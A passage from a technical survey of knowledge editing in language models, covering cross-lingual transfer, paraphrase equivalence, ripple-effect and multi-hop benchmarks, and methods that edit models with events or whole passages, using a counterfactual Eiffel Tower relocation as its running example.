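A translation changes the name along with all the other words. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, calculated the same $\beta$ for translated prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked at about 0.4 for German, in one of the earlier layers, but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

They also edited CounterFact facts in English with AlphaEdit and tested them in other languages. The new answer was more probable than the old one for 97.0 per cent of edits when tested in English, 89.6 in German, 58.7 in Hindi, 57.9 in Chinese and 54.1 in Urdu. Some of the successes in Hindi, Chinese and Urdu may not come from the edit. If the model never learned the original fact in Urdu, for example, the new answer may be more probable by chance.

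Raising $\beta$ wouldn't be enough, because another language may also need a different value. Let $r_1$ be the change that the edit makes for the English key and $r_2$ the change that the other language needs. Verma and colleagues split $r_2$ into $\gamma r_1$, which points in the same direction as $r_1$, and a perpendicular part $r_2^{\perp}$. The relative squared error is then

$$\frac{\lVert r_2-\beta r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}=(\gamma-\beta)^2+\frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

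Suppose $r_1=(5,0)$ and $r_2=(2,4)$, so that $\gamma=0.4$. Even if $\beta$ is exactly 0.4, the second term is still $16/25=0.64$, because the English edit does nothing in the direction where the other language needs a component of 4. This perpendicular part was the main obstacle to transfer in the measurements. Training the model to make its keys more alike across languages raised $\beta$ substantially but only partly improved the transfer of edits.

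The user can instead put both languages in the request. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) tested this in *CLM-Bench* with 1,010 counterfactual edits that they created in Chinese and then matched with English versions. They avoided translating an English collection because such translations often sound unnatural and leave out people and places that matter in China. The table shows Llama3-8B's accuracy, in per cent, after they edited 1,000 of these facts with MEMIT.

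| Language of the request | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| Both | 63.2 | 72.7 |

The 44.4 per cent score in Chinese after English edits may be close to what the unedited model would score, so it may not be evidence of partial transfer. PMET, a related method, scored 42 to 43 per cent in Chinese and about 20 per cent in English, whichever language the edit request used. Hu and colleagues also gave the English and Chinese versions of one edit different targets, and the model then gave a different answer in each language. A user could presumably make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome when asked in English and in Milan when asked in Chinese.

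Adding a second language can also lower accuracy, since it doubles the number of edit requests. With AlphaEdit on the same model, English accuracy was 65.0 per cent after edits in English alone and 19.6 per cent after edits in both languages.

### Six rewordings of the Eiffel Tower edit

A careful user might write this paraphrase set:

| Prompt | Target | What differs from the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
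| The Eiffel Tower can be found in | Rome | Synonyms |
| Which city has the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Word order, and a question |
| A page about tax law, then "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | Rome | Long text in front |
| The Iron Lady, Gustave Eiffel's tower, stands in | Rome | The name |
| La tour Eiffel se trouve à | Rome | French |
| Der Eiffelturm steht in | Rom | German |

A model that gets all six right is more useful than one that completes a single sentence. But the set still doesn't specify whether the tower stood in Paris in 1950, whether a crew ever took it apart, what now stands on its site in Paris, or when the Romans first saw it. It also doesn't specify which country the tower is in, which requires a second fact, that Rome is in Italy.

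All six statements are true whether engineers moved the tower to Rome or Eiffel's company built it there. After reading the first, a reader shouldn't think the move more or less likely because of the other five. A hundred more rewordings wouldn't change that, but varied documents could describe the move.

### Who decides that two wordings are equivalent

All this assumes that the prompts in a paraphrase set mean the same thing. The first four pairs below come from zsRE or from the instructions for writing it.

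| Pair | A case where the answers differ |
|---|---|
| "In which country is x?" and "Where is x?" | For Mexico City, "North America" answers only the second |
| "Who is x married to?" and "Who did x marry?" | Angela Merkel has married twice |
| "In which university did x study?" and "Where did x graduate from?" | x left without a degree |
| "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and a question about the year of its launch | The tank was ordered in one year and launched in another |
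| "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Where was the Eiffel Tower built?" | Someone has moved the tower |

Levy and colleagues used the first pair to show why a question can be too general, and they left such judgements to their workers. De Cao and colleagues instead used the unedited model as a filter, keeping a machine-made rewording only if the model gave the same answer to it as to the original prompt.

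Keeping only the rewordings that the model answers the same way as the original removes some bad translations. It also removes good rewordings that the model answers differently, and an edit may be especially likely to fail on those. In fact-checking, where there are only two possible answers, a claim with a different meaning can easily get the same answer and be kept. Edited models did better on human-written rewordings than on machine-made ones, and De Cao and colleagues suspect that some of the machine-made ones weren't equivalent or fluent.

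The filter also compares answers from before the edit, so it can accept "Where was the Eiffel Tower built?" as a rewording of "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" because the answer to both is "Paris". If the second question enters the training set with the target "Rome", the request also specifies that the tower was built in Rome, perhaps without the user noticing. If it enters the test set with that target, a model that correctly treats the tower as having moved is marked wrong for answering "Paris".

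Alternative names carry the same risk. A language model asked for other names for the Eiffel Tower might suggest "the iron tower by the Seine", which no longer describes it after the edit. "The Iron Lady" was also Margaret Thatcher's nickname, so an edit that uses it alone could affect answers about Thatcher. A user could check each rewording for this edit by asking whether it would still have the same answer as the original wording if the tower had moved to Rome last week.

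## Adding the facts that follow from the edit

A user who wants the edited model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy can add that to the request as a separate fact. The user can also add that the nearest river is the Tiber and that visitors should fly to Rome. Such a list could go on indefinitely, so someone has to decide what to include. Researchers have written lists like this to test edited models and to train them.

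### Entailed and neutral statements

*Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2021) pairs edits with two kinds of statement. An entailed statement must be true if the edit is true. A local neutral statement is about the same subject but doesn't logically depend on the edit. For example, for the edit "A viper is a vertebrate", the entailed statement is "A viper has a brain" and the neutral one is "A viper is venomous".

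They used such statements to train a learned editor based on KE, with a loss that has a term for each kind of data:

$$\lambda_1\,\ell(x,y^*)+\lambda_2\,\overline{\ell}_P+\lambda_3\,\overline{\ell}_E+\lambda_4\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_N+\lambda_5\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_R$$

The first term is the usual loss on the edit. The next two are average losses on rewordings ($P$) and entailed statements ($E$). The last two measure how far the model's predictions move on neutral statements ($N$) and on other random prompts ($R$). The $\lambda$s weight the terms. Each entailed statement has its own target, so the right answer can be "Italy" for one prompt and "Rome" for another.

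The new editor's gains were modest. On a collection of true-or-false claims, models edited with it judged 75.5 per cent of entailed statements correctly, compared with 74.5 per cent for KE and 72.5 per cent for plain gradient descent. Each figure is uncertain by about four points, which is more than the differences between them. On a separate collection, the new editor preserved 47.9 per cent of the answers to neutral prompts, compared with about 41 per cent for the other two, so it changed more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same.

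Sorting statements into entailed and neutral is also harder than the viper example suggests, because a fact can change the probability of a statement it neither entails nor contradicts. In Hase and colleagues' 2024 example of a new species, learning that the animal is a vertebrate can change the probability that it is venomous.

### Six kinds of ripple effect

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the other facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. It calls the number of these facts the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit because it would change the Colosseum's country, the language people speak in Rome and many other facts.

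Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. The table applies its six criteria to the Eiffel Tower.

| Criterion | What it tests | Prompt | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Rules that relations obey, such as "whatever is in a city is in that city's country" | The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | Italy |
| Compositionality I | Joining the edit to a fact about the new object | The river that runs through the Eiffel Tower's city is the | Tiber |
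| Compositionality II | Joining a fact about another subject to the edit | The restaurant Le Jules Verne is in a tower in the city of | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Another name for the subject | The Iron Lady is in the city of | Rome |
| Preservation | Other objects of the same subject and relation | None, since a tower is in only one city | None |
| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that don't depend on the edit | The main material of the Eiffel Tower is | Iron |

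Preservation would apply if the edit instead added the tower to a list of Rome's landmarks. The Colosseum should then stay on the list.

To produce such tests in bulk, Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations from Wikidata. For each one, they listed by hand the relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. For instance, changing someone's mother can change their siblings, aunts and uncles. A program then produced an average of 19 to 27 test prompts for each of 4,000 edits. Half of the edits were facts recently added to Wikidata, and the rest were false statements, 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only test prompts that relied on facts the model already got right.

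Even so, methods that change weights averaged only 38 to 66 per cent correct across the models tested in 2023. They handled other names for the subject well, with at least 86.8 per cent correct in every setting. They did much worse on logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 per cent on these for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, worked better. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average.

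In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in only 20.5 per cent. It declined to answer in 45 per cent and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in the rest. RippleEdits counts a reply such as "unknown" as a failure, although it may be the most sensible reply when an edit is compatible with several possible worlds.

Cohen and colleagues checked a sample of 200 test prompts and found that the subject and object were always of the right type for the relation, which rules out prompts like "The capital of Hillary Clinton is". The check doesn't establish that the expected answer follows from the edit. In their opening example, an edit changes Lionel Messi's team, and his league and country of residence may change with it. The league follows from the team, but the country of residence may not, because a footballer can live in a different country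 from his team.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict which consequences an edited model would get right. They computed the gradient of the probability of each answer with respect to the model's weights, and then the cosine of the angle between the gradients for two facts. The idea is easiest to see for a small training step of size $\eta$ that makes answer $a_x$ more probable. It changes the probability of answer $a_y$ by approximately

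$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta P(a_x\mid q_x)\cdot\nabla_\theta P(a_y\mid q_y)$$

where $q_x$ and $q_y$ are the two prompts. If the gradients are perpendicular, the product is zero and the step hardly affects the second fact. If they point the same way, both probabilities rise together. The cosine correlated with success on RippleEdits, with a coefficient of up to 0.85, although Qin and colleagues did not establish that it was the cause.

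Two facts can have similar gradients without any logical connection between them. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". They also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. Qin and colleagues counted "Arabic" as correct, but someone who became a Syrian citizen last year might still speak only English.

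### Questions that join several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on multi-hop questions, which require the model to join two, three or four facts in a chain where the object of each fact is the subject of the next. In one record, the original chain runs from the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, to his employer, Pixar, and to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question asks for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, so the answer should change from Emeryville to Beijing.

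The benchmark has 9,218 records with counterfactual edits and 1,868 with real changes, such as a new British prime minister. Zhong and colleagues left out chains containing an unedited fact that GPT-J couldn't recall. They wrote three versions of each question with ChatGPT and counted a record as correct if the model answered any of them correctly. The table gives GPT-J's results on counterfactual edits, in per cent. For the last column, the prompts included worked examples that showed the model how to write out its reasoning.

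| Method | Recalled every single fact in the chain | Multi-hop question | Multi-hop question, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited GPT-J scored 40.5 per cent against the original answers, so it often failed to combine facts it knew. The edited models did far worse, even when they could recall every fact separately.

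ROME ties the new value to a name, which may explain part of this. The name appears in "Which river runs through the city of the Eiffel Tower?" but not in "Which city is home to the tower with the restaurant Le Jules Verne?", so for the second question the model has to work out the name internally, perhaps too late for the edited layer to act on it. If the model first writes "Le Jules Verne is in the Eiffel Tower", the name is in the text and the edit can take effect. This fits the rise from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent with written reasoning.

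*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the two cases in its tests of GPT-J. The edit supplies the first fact in 240 questions and the second in 359. It also tests the model on each fact alone, which helps a researcher tell whether a wrong final answer comes from the edited fact, damage to the other fact, or a failure to join them.

Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the edits as sentences and has the model split each question into smaller ones. After each tentative answer, MeLLo retrieves the closest edit and has the model check whether it contradicts the answer. With MeLLo, GPT-J reached 38.9 per cent and GPT-3.5 reached 52.1 per cent, though GPT-3.5 fell to 30.9 per cent when the memory held the edits from 3,000 records at once.

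Every multi-hop question also has a deduction anchor, the knowledge that stays fixed, and the anchor is not always the obvious one. In the *WALL-E* record, the anchor is that James Watt still worked for the University of Glasgow. But someone who had to accept that Watt created *WALL-E* might well conclude that he worked for Pixar. The answer would then still be Emeryville, which the benchmark marks wrong.

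Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, point out a similar problem in RippleEdits. Suppose an edit makes someone a graduate of a certain university, and the test question is which city they studied in. If the model and Wikidata place the university in different cities, the model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong. They propose dropping such questions, replacing the intermediate fact with the model's version, or stating that fact in the prompt.

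### When the consequence is only probable

The answer keys of RippleEdits and MQuAKE treat each consequence as certain. In 2024, Hase and colleagues tested consequences that are only probable by building an artificial world and comparing an edited model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner that had the same evidence.

Hase and colleagues took people, places and other subjects from Wikidata and generated short sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Five relations each influenced another one. For example, education influenced occupation, and place of birth influenced citizenship. The corpus was noisy and sometimes had different objects for the same subject and relation, but the correct object was always the most frequent. Some sentences also used "and", "or", "not", "is true" or "is false". The finished corpus had 204 million tokens and contained 100,000 true facts.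 They trained a model with 83 million parameters on it from scratch for about five passes, after which the model could recall more than 90 per cent of the facts.

The Bayesian reasoner works by counting. It starts with a count of 1 for every possible object and adds 1 for each sentence that states it. If $n_o$ is the number of sentences that say person $s$ attended school $o$, then

$$P(o\mid s)=\frac{1+n_o}{\sum_{o'}(1+n_{o'})},\qquad P(\text{job}\mid s)=\sum_{o}P(\text{job}\mid o)\,P(o\mid s)$$

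The second formula averages over the schools the person may have attended. The reasoner estimates $P(\text{job}\mid o)$ from the occupations of everyone who attended school $o$. An edit counts as a new observation with a large weight, such as that of 1,000 sentences.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the corpus has eight sentences stating that a person attended school A, two that she attended school B, and none that she attended school C. The edit inserts the claim that she attended C.

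| School | Sentences in the corpus | Probability before the edit | Probability after the edit | Chance that a student becomes a politician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9/13 = 0.692 | 9/1013 = 0.009 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 3/13 = 0.231 | 3/1013 = 0.003 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 1/13 = 0.077 | 1001/1013 = 0.988 | 0.7 |

Before the edit, the probability that she is a politician is $0.692\times0.1+0.231\times0.2+0.077\times0.7\approx0.17$. After the edit, the same calculation gives about 0.69, even though the request mentions only her school.

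The weight of the edit is also part of the specification, but an ordinary edit request doesn't state it. Hase and colleagues also tried the smallest weight that gives the new object a probability of at least 0.95. In the toy example, that takes 227 sentences and makes the probability of "politician" 0.67.

They then made 5,000 edits, fine-tuning the model with a rank-one change to some of its feed-forward weights. The table gives the percentage of cases where the model's answer to the dependent question matched the Bayesian reasoner's most probable answer. It covers only the edits that changed the reasoner's answer.

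| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, such as a person's school | 90 | 100 |
| The dependent fact, such as the same person's occupation | 97 | 1 |
| The edited relation for someone else | 91 | 90 |
| The dependent relation for someone else | 98 | 98 |

The right answer changed in all these cases, so a model that kept its old answers would score zero. The fall from 97 to 1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model forgot people's occupations. The edit was nearly perfect in its reliability and its effect on facts about other people, but almost none of the change carried over to the dependent facts. The average gap between the model's probabilities for these facts and the reasoner's grew from 0.34 to 0.59. Over all 5,000 edits, accuracy on dependent facts fell only from 93 to 76 per cent, because the right answer often stayed the same.

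In one case, Hase and colleagues changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. The model learned this sentence but not the same sentence with "is true" at the end, which is a failure of simple logic. It also kept Coates's occupation as Hollywood producer, whereas the Bayesian reasoner changed it to politician.

The reasoner's choice is debatable. Its formula counts Coates's occupation only as one entry in a school's statistics and gives no special weight to the sentences that state it. This is correct in the artificial world, because a person's school determines the odds of each occupation stated in the corpus. But a biographer who had read several times that Coates was a producer, and then learned that Coates attended a different university, would normally still believe Coates was a producer, though they might find it surprising. Human readers might therefore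 agree with the edited model in some of the cases that count as failures.

The model was also tiny by current standards, and it never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues say a larger one might do better. The experiment still shows that a successful edit with little side damage can leave probable consequences unchanged, and it provides a way to measure how large this failure is.

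### Training on the consequences

An obvious remedy is to include the edit's consequences in the request. Writing them by hand is slow, so Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had the model write them. They gave Llama-2-7B the edit as text and prompted it for statements that follow. They discarded any that contradicted the edit, turned the rest into questions with answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. In the version that worked best with few edits, the model first recalled related facts and then combined them with the edit. If the edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model might recall that Rome is in Italy and write "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" with the answer "Italy".

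With ten edits from MQuAKE, fine-tuning on the edits alone gave 0.7 per cent accuracy on multi-hop questions, and adding consequences of this kind raised it to 41.7 per cent. Each edit had only three test questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is large. The advantage was smaller with 1,000 edits, where accuracy was 4.1 per cent without consequences and 15.4 per cent with the best mixture of them.

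The method also helped with reversed statements. After training on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the ordinary fine-tuned model named the child of a given parent in 2.2 per cent of cases. Adding generated consequences raised this to 48.3 per cent but lowered accuracy in the original direction from 95.3 to 87.9 per cent.

When a model writes out the consequences of an edit, it also adds details that the request left open. One of Akyürek and colleagues' examples starts from the false statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom, and the model adds that the UK is famous for country music, which is plausible but doesn't follow. Given an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model could write in one statement that engineers brought the tower from Paris and in another that Romans watched it being built in 1889. When Akyürek and colleagues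 use the method for editing, they check each statement against the edit but not against the other statements, so both would pass and the model would train on two incompatible histories.

ChainEdit gives the model less freedom because rules determine which facts to add. Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for chains of relations that often lead to the same object as a single relation. For instance, following a person's birthplace to its country often leads to the person's nationality. They found 3,120 candidate rules and used a language model to judge which hold generally enough to keep. Under one rule, a person's mother is the father's spouse. When an edit changes someone's father, ChainEdit prompts the model for the new father's spouse, makes a new triple from the answer, and edits both facts together.

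On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the implied facts to the request raised MEMIT's score for logical generalisation in RippleEdits from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent. Reliability dropped from 99.8 to 90.0 per cent because MEMIT handles several edits to one subject badly, but with a modified MEMIT it dropped by less than a point. The score for joining facts, which combines the two compositionality tests, rose only from 34.3 to 37.4 per cent. Dong and colleagues had mined rules for the relations that RippleEdits uses, so many of the logical questions probably matched facts that the method had added. The small gain in joining facts suggests that the model mostly learned the added facts and not how to use the edit more widely.

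Rules can also leave a choice open. A person's father is normally the father of that person's siblings. If an edit makes Alice and Bob siblings, then either Alice's father becomes Bob's or Bob's becomes Alice's, depending on whose family adopted the other child. ChainEdit can store both versions of the rule and let the user pick. This is better than having the model apply one without the user's knowledge, though the user has to know which version is true.

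### Letting the model work them out

Ye and colleagues argued in October 2026 that much of this effort may be unnecessary. They think an edit only has to install the new fact, because a capable model can already combine facts when it can write a full reply. The usual tests don't allow full replies.

They therefore edited four chat models, one fact at a time, and asked each a multi-hop question in its normal chat format, with no instruction to reason step by step. After changing Spike Hughes's origin to Philadelphia, for example, they asked which famous food is associated with the city Hughes comes from. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for "factuality", meaning whether it used the new fact and drew the right conclusion from it. A reply based on the old fact scored 0. Human raters gave very similar scores to a sample of 100 replies. The table shows the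 averages, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The low scores of the unedited models show that the edits caused the higher scores. ROME scored 65.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, where 56.7 per cent of the replies got full marks and 24.2 per cent got zero, so the model usually either used the new fact completely or ignored it. In 81.3 per cent of the correct cases, the edited model first stated the edited fact and then took the next step. The unedited model answered in the same way in 75 per cent of its correct cases, so the edit had hardly changed how it reasoned.

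This is strong evidence that the older tests underestimated what edited models can do with a new fact, but weaker evidence that general ability drives the result. The scores for ROME and MEMIT rise from the weakest model to the strongest, but those for fine-tuning and MEND don't rise steadily. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, came within six points of Llama-3.1-8B after ROME edits. Ye and colleagues also don't report how an unedited model does with the new fact in its prompt. That comparison would show how many of the zeros come from a faulty edit and how many from missing knowledge, such as what food Philadelphia is known for.

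The multi-hop questions also make the task easier by repeating the relation in the edit, which everyday questions often don't do. For example, "the city where Spike Hughes originates from" directs the model to the new fact. A user who asks which metro line to take to the Eiffel Tower doesn't mention a city, so the model has to recognize that the answer depends on one. It may also have learned the Paris line as a separate fact. Training on consequences could help most with questions like this, but Ye and colleagues didn't include such a method in their comparison.

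Every consequence they tested follows deductively from the edit and one further fact. The experiment therefore doesn't cover cases like the politician example, where the model would have to change its estimate of an occupation after learning about a school. It also doesn't show that the edits were narrow, since the same Qwen model failed most of the plain-text same-subject tests after ROME edits.

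Some of the fluent replies also contain new errors. After a MEMIT edit that moved Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, Qwen3.5-9B correctly listed Switzerland's four official languages, but it also put the station in the canton of Aargau, which the edit doesn't mention. After another edit made Tamil the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play by Federico García Lorca, the model named the places where Tamil is official and called the work a Tamil epic poem. The edit could also mean that Lorca wrote the play in Tamil, and the request gave the model no reason to choose either reading.

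## Writing the edit as an event or a passage of text

A short account of what happened can give the model a reason to choose one reading over another. For the Eiffel Tower, a user might write this relocation notice:

> In March 2020, engineers finished moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They took apart the tower, which had stood on the Champ de Mars since 1889, and rebuilt it beside the Tiber.

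The table lists the five earlier questions that had two possible answers when the request was only "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". It repeats the invented credences for someone who knows only that sentence and adds invented credences for someone who has also read the notice and believes it.

| Question | Knowing only "it is in Rome" | After the notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tower stand in Paris in 1950? | 0.70 | 1.00 | It stood there from 1889 until the move |
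| Has a crew ever taken the tower apart? | 0.68 | 1.00 | The engineers did |
| Do most Romans over 60 remember the city without it? | 0.69 | 0.99 | It arrived in 2020 |
| Did Roman officials approve the building work in the 1880s? | 0.27 | 0.00 | The building work was in Paris |
| Did Rome host the World's Fair of 1889? | 0.18 | 0.00 | Paris did, and a move in 2020 can't change that |

The notice doesn't mention the World's Fair or anyone's memories, so a reader answers questions about them by assuming that everything before the move stays as it was. The notice therefore implies a deduction anchor, the existing knowledge to hold fixed, without anyone having to list it.

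The notice leaves other questions open, such as whether the restaurant Le Jules Verne moved with the tower or stayed in Paris, and who paid for the move. The right answer to these questions is "I don't know", which the tests described in earlier sections didn't reward.

### Turning facts into events

Liu and colleagues, who introduced deduction anchors in *EVEDIT*, built a benchmark of the same name to test this kind of request. They had GPT-3.5 discard the CounterFact edits that no future event could bring about, then write a short description of an event for each of the 15,157 that remained. In one, the musician Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, discovers a passion for the piano in 2024, and prepares for a solo piano concert in 2025.

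For 500 of the events, GPT-3.5 also wrote five questions about each one. Four can be answered from the event, such as which instrument Yasuda played until 2023. The model should reply "I don't know" to the fifth, which the event doesn't answer, such as how many hours Yasuda practises every day.

The benchmark discards edits that can't come true in the future, such as a change to a person's birthplace, and keeps those that can, such as moving a tower. This leaves little room for corrections of old errors, so in Katsuno and Mendelzon's terms the benchmark tests updates rather than revisions. An event can also fail to match the original edit. In one event, the band Anaal Nathrakh forms in Birmingham and relocates to Philadelphia. If the CounterFact edit was about where the band formed, it is still false after the event.

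Liu and colleagues first checked whether events make a model more certain. They put either the bare fact or the event in the prompt of an unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat, sampled five answers to each question, and averaged their log probabilities. Certainty was generally higher with the event. They found the same with two other models, and with questions that GPT-3.5 had written from triples alone. However, this measure doesn't test whether the answers are right, so a model that confidently answers that Yasuda practices three hours a day also counts as certain.

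They then proposed a way to train on events, called Self-Edit:

1. The unedited model writes questions about the event.
2. The same model answers them with the event in its prompt. Its instructions are to reply "I don't know" when the event doesn't contain the answer.
3. Fine-tuning trains the model to respond to each question, now without the event in the prompt, by writing out the event and then the answer. The researchers remove the written-out event before scoring.

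The second step can add new errors. In one training example that Liu and colleagues print, the question is how long Yasuda played the violin professionally, and the model answers "10 years". That number is not in the event, so the fine-tuned model would learn an invented detail as part of the edit.

The next table shows how consistent the answers to answerable questions were with the event, as rated by an automatic scorer from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned models in the last two rows had learned 100 events even when the test covered only one.

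| Method | 1 event | 10 events | 59 events | 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.347 | 0.349 | 0.345 | 0.356 |
| ROME | 0.344 | 0.336 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 0.342 | 0.340 | – | – |
| Events in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.662 | 0.495 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the events | – | – | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.523 | 0.517 |

Putting the events in the prompt worked best when there were few of them. With 59 events, the most that fit into Llama 2's context window, Self-Edit did slightly better.

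ROME and MEMIT were at a disadvantage because they received each event as three to six triples from GPT-3.5. The four triples for Yasuda mention only the piano, so no editing method could have learned from them that Yasuda played the violin until 2023. ROME also damaged the model's writing. After an edit with the event about Anaal Nathrakh, the output was almost entirely "UK-based Birmingham", repeated dozens of times.

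Self-Edit was much worse at identifying questions that an event does not answer. It replied "I don't know" to 32 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and only 29.6 per cent of its "I don't know" replies were to such questions. Together, these figures give an F1 score of 0.308. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0.333, because one question in five is unanswerable.

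### Reciting a passage and answering questions about it

Fine-tuning directly on the events did not improve the model's ability to answer questions. This may be because of how the loss treats a passage. A passage $c$ is trained in the same way as a one-word answer, with a prompt $x$ such as "Introduce the Eiffel Tower" and the usual loss, $-\log p(c\mid x)$. This loss scores each token only as a continuation of the prompt and the earlier tokens in the passage. Training on the relocation notice therefore makes "Rome" probable after "In March 2020, engineers finished moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to". By the non-identifiability argument, a model could recite the whole notice perfectly and still answer "Paris" when asked where the tower is.

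Several methods were designed for such passages. UnKE (Deng et al., 2024) trains whole layers instead of only the feed-forward modules that MEMIT changes, so the edit can change more parameters. AnyEdit (Jiang et al., 2025) splits the passage into chunks of equal length and makes one edit at the last token of each. The UnKE paper also introduced UnKEBench, a benchmark of passages that each contain several facts. Another benchmark, AKEW, includes passages made from single facts in CounterFact and MQuAKE.

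Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, examined whether models edited in this way can use the facts they have learned. They paired each passage with a generic prompt such as "introduce X", so that the request didn't reveal which facts the test would cover. They used two tests:

- In UnKEBench, each passage contains five facts. The edited model answers one question about the whole passage and then a question about each fact.
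- In a version of MQuAKE, each request has two to four facts, and each fact has its own passage. The model answers questions about single facts and multi-hop questions that join them.

They also measured diversity, or how much the model's answers to different questions about one passage differ. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with edit requests applied one at a time. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, and HPSE is the new method.

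| Method | Whole passage | Its separate facts | Diversity | Single facts (MQuAKE) | Multi-hop (MQuAKE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 19.2 | 15.3 | 88.3 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| UnKE | 34.0 | 25.3 | 87.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| AnyEdit | 36.3 | 30.6 | 83.2 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| COIN | 71.0 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 43.9 | 10.7 |
| LoRA | 64.1 | 46.6 | 63.2 | 73.3 | 32.0 |
| LoRA with HPSE | 73.3 | 58.5 | 61.5 | 83.2 | 54.7 |

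UnKE and AnyEdit did poorly even on the whole passage, although they were designed for this task. The generic prompt may have contributed, since the original UnKEBench prompts reveal which facts are new.

A high score for separate facts can also be misleading. COIN, a fine-tuning method meant to make facts less dependent on the text around them, scored 73.4 on these questions with another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its diversity was only 17.4. Asked which artists the songwriter Elvin Penner had written hits for, the model started reciting the entire passage about him. The passage contains the right names, Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran, so a grader can find them, but a user who wanted a short answer would have to search for it. A model that can only recite also can't easily combine the fact with others. On the same model, COIN scored 75.7 on single facts in MQuAKE and 12.0 on multi-hop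 questions.

### Learning from a model that has read the passage

Because a model can usually answer questions about a passage in its prompt, HPSE uses the unedited model, with the passage in its prompt, as a teacher. The student is the model being edited, which doesn't have the passage. HPSE trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas Self-Edit used a similar teacher but trained only on its finished answers.

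In the simplest version, the student writes a response and the teacher's probabilities correct it at each token. This often fails for new facts. A student that knows nothing about the tower's move may write several sentences about Parisian architecture, and the teacher's corrections to those sentences contain little about Rome. HPSE therefore lets the teacher write the next token when two conditions hold:

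$$\log\frac{p^*(v)}{p_\theta(v)}>\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad p^*(v)>\kappa$$

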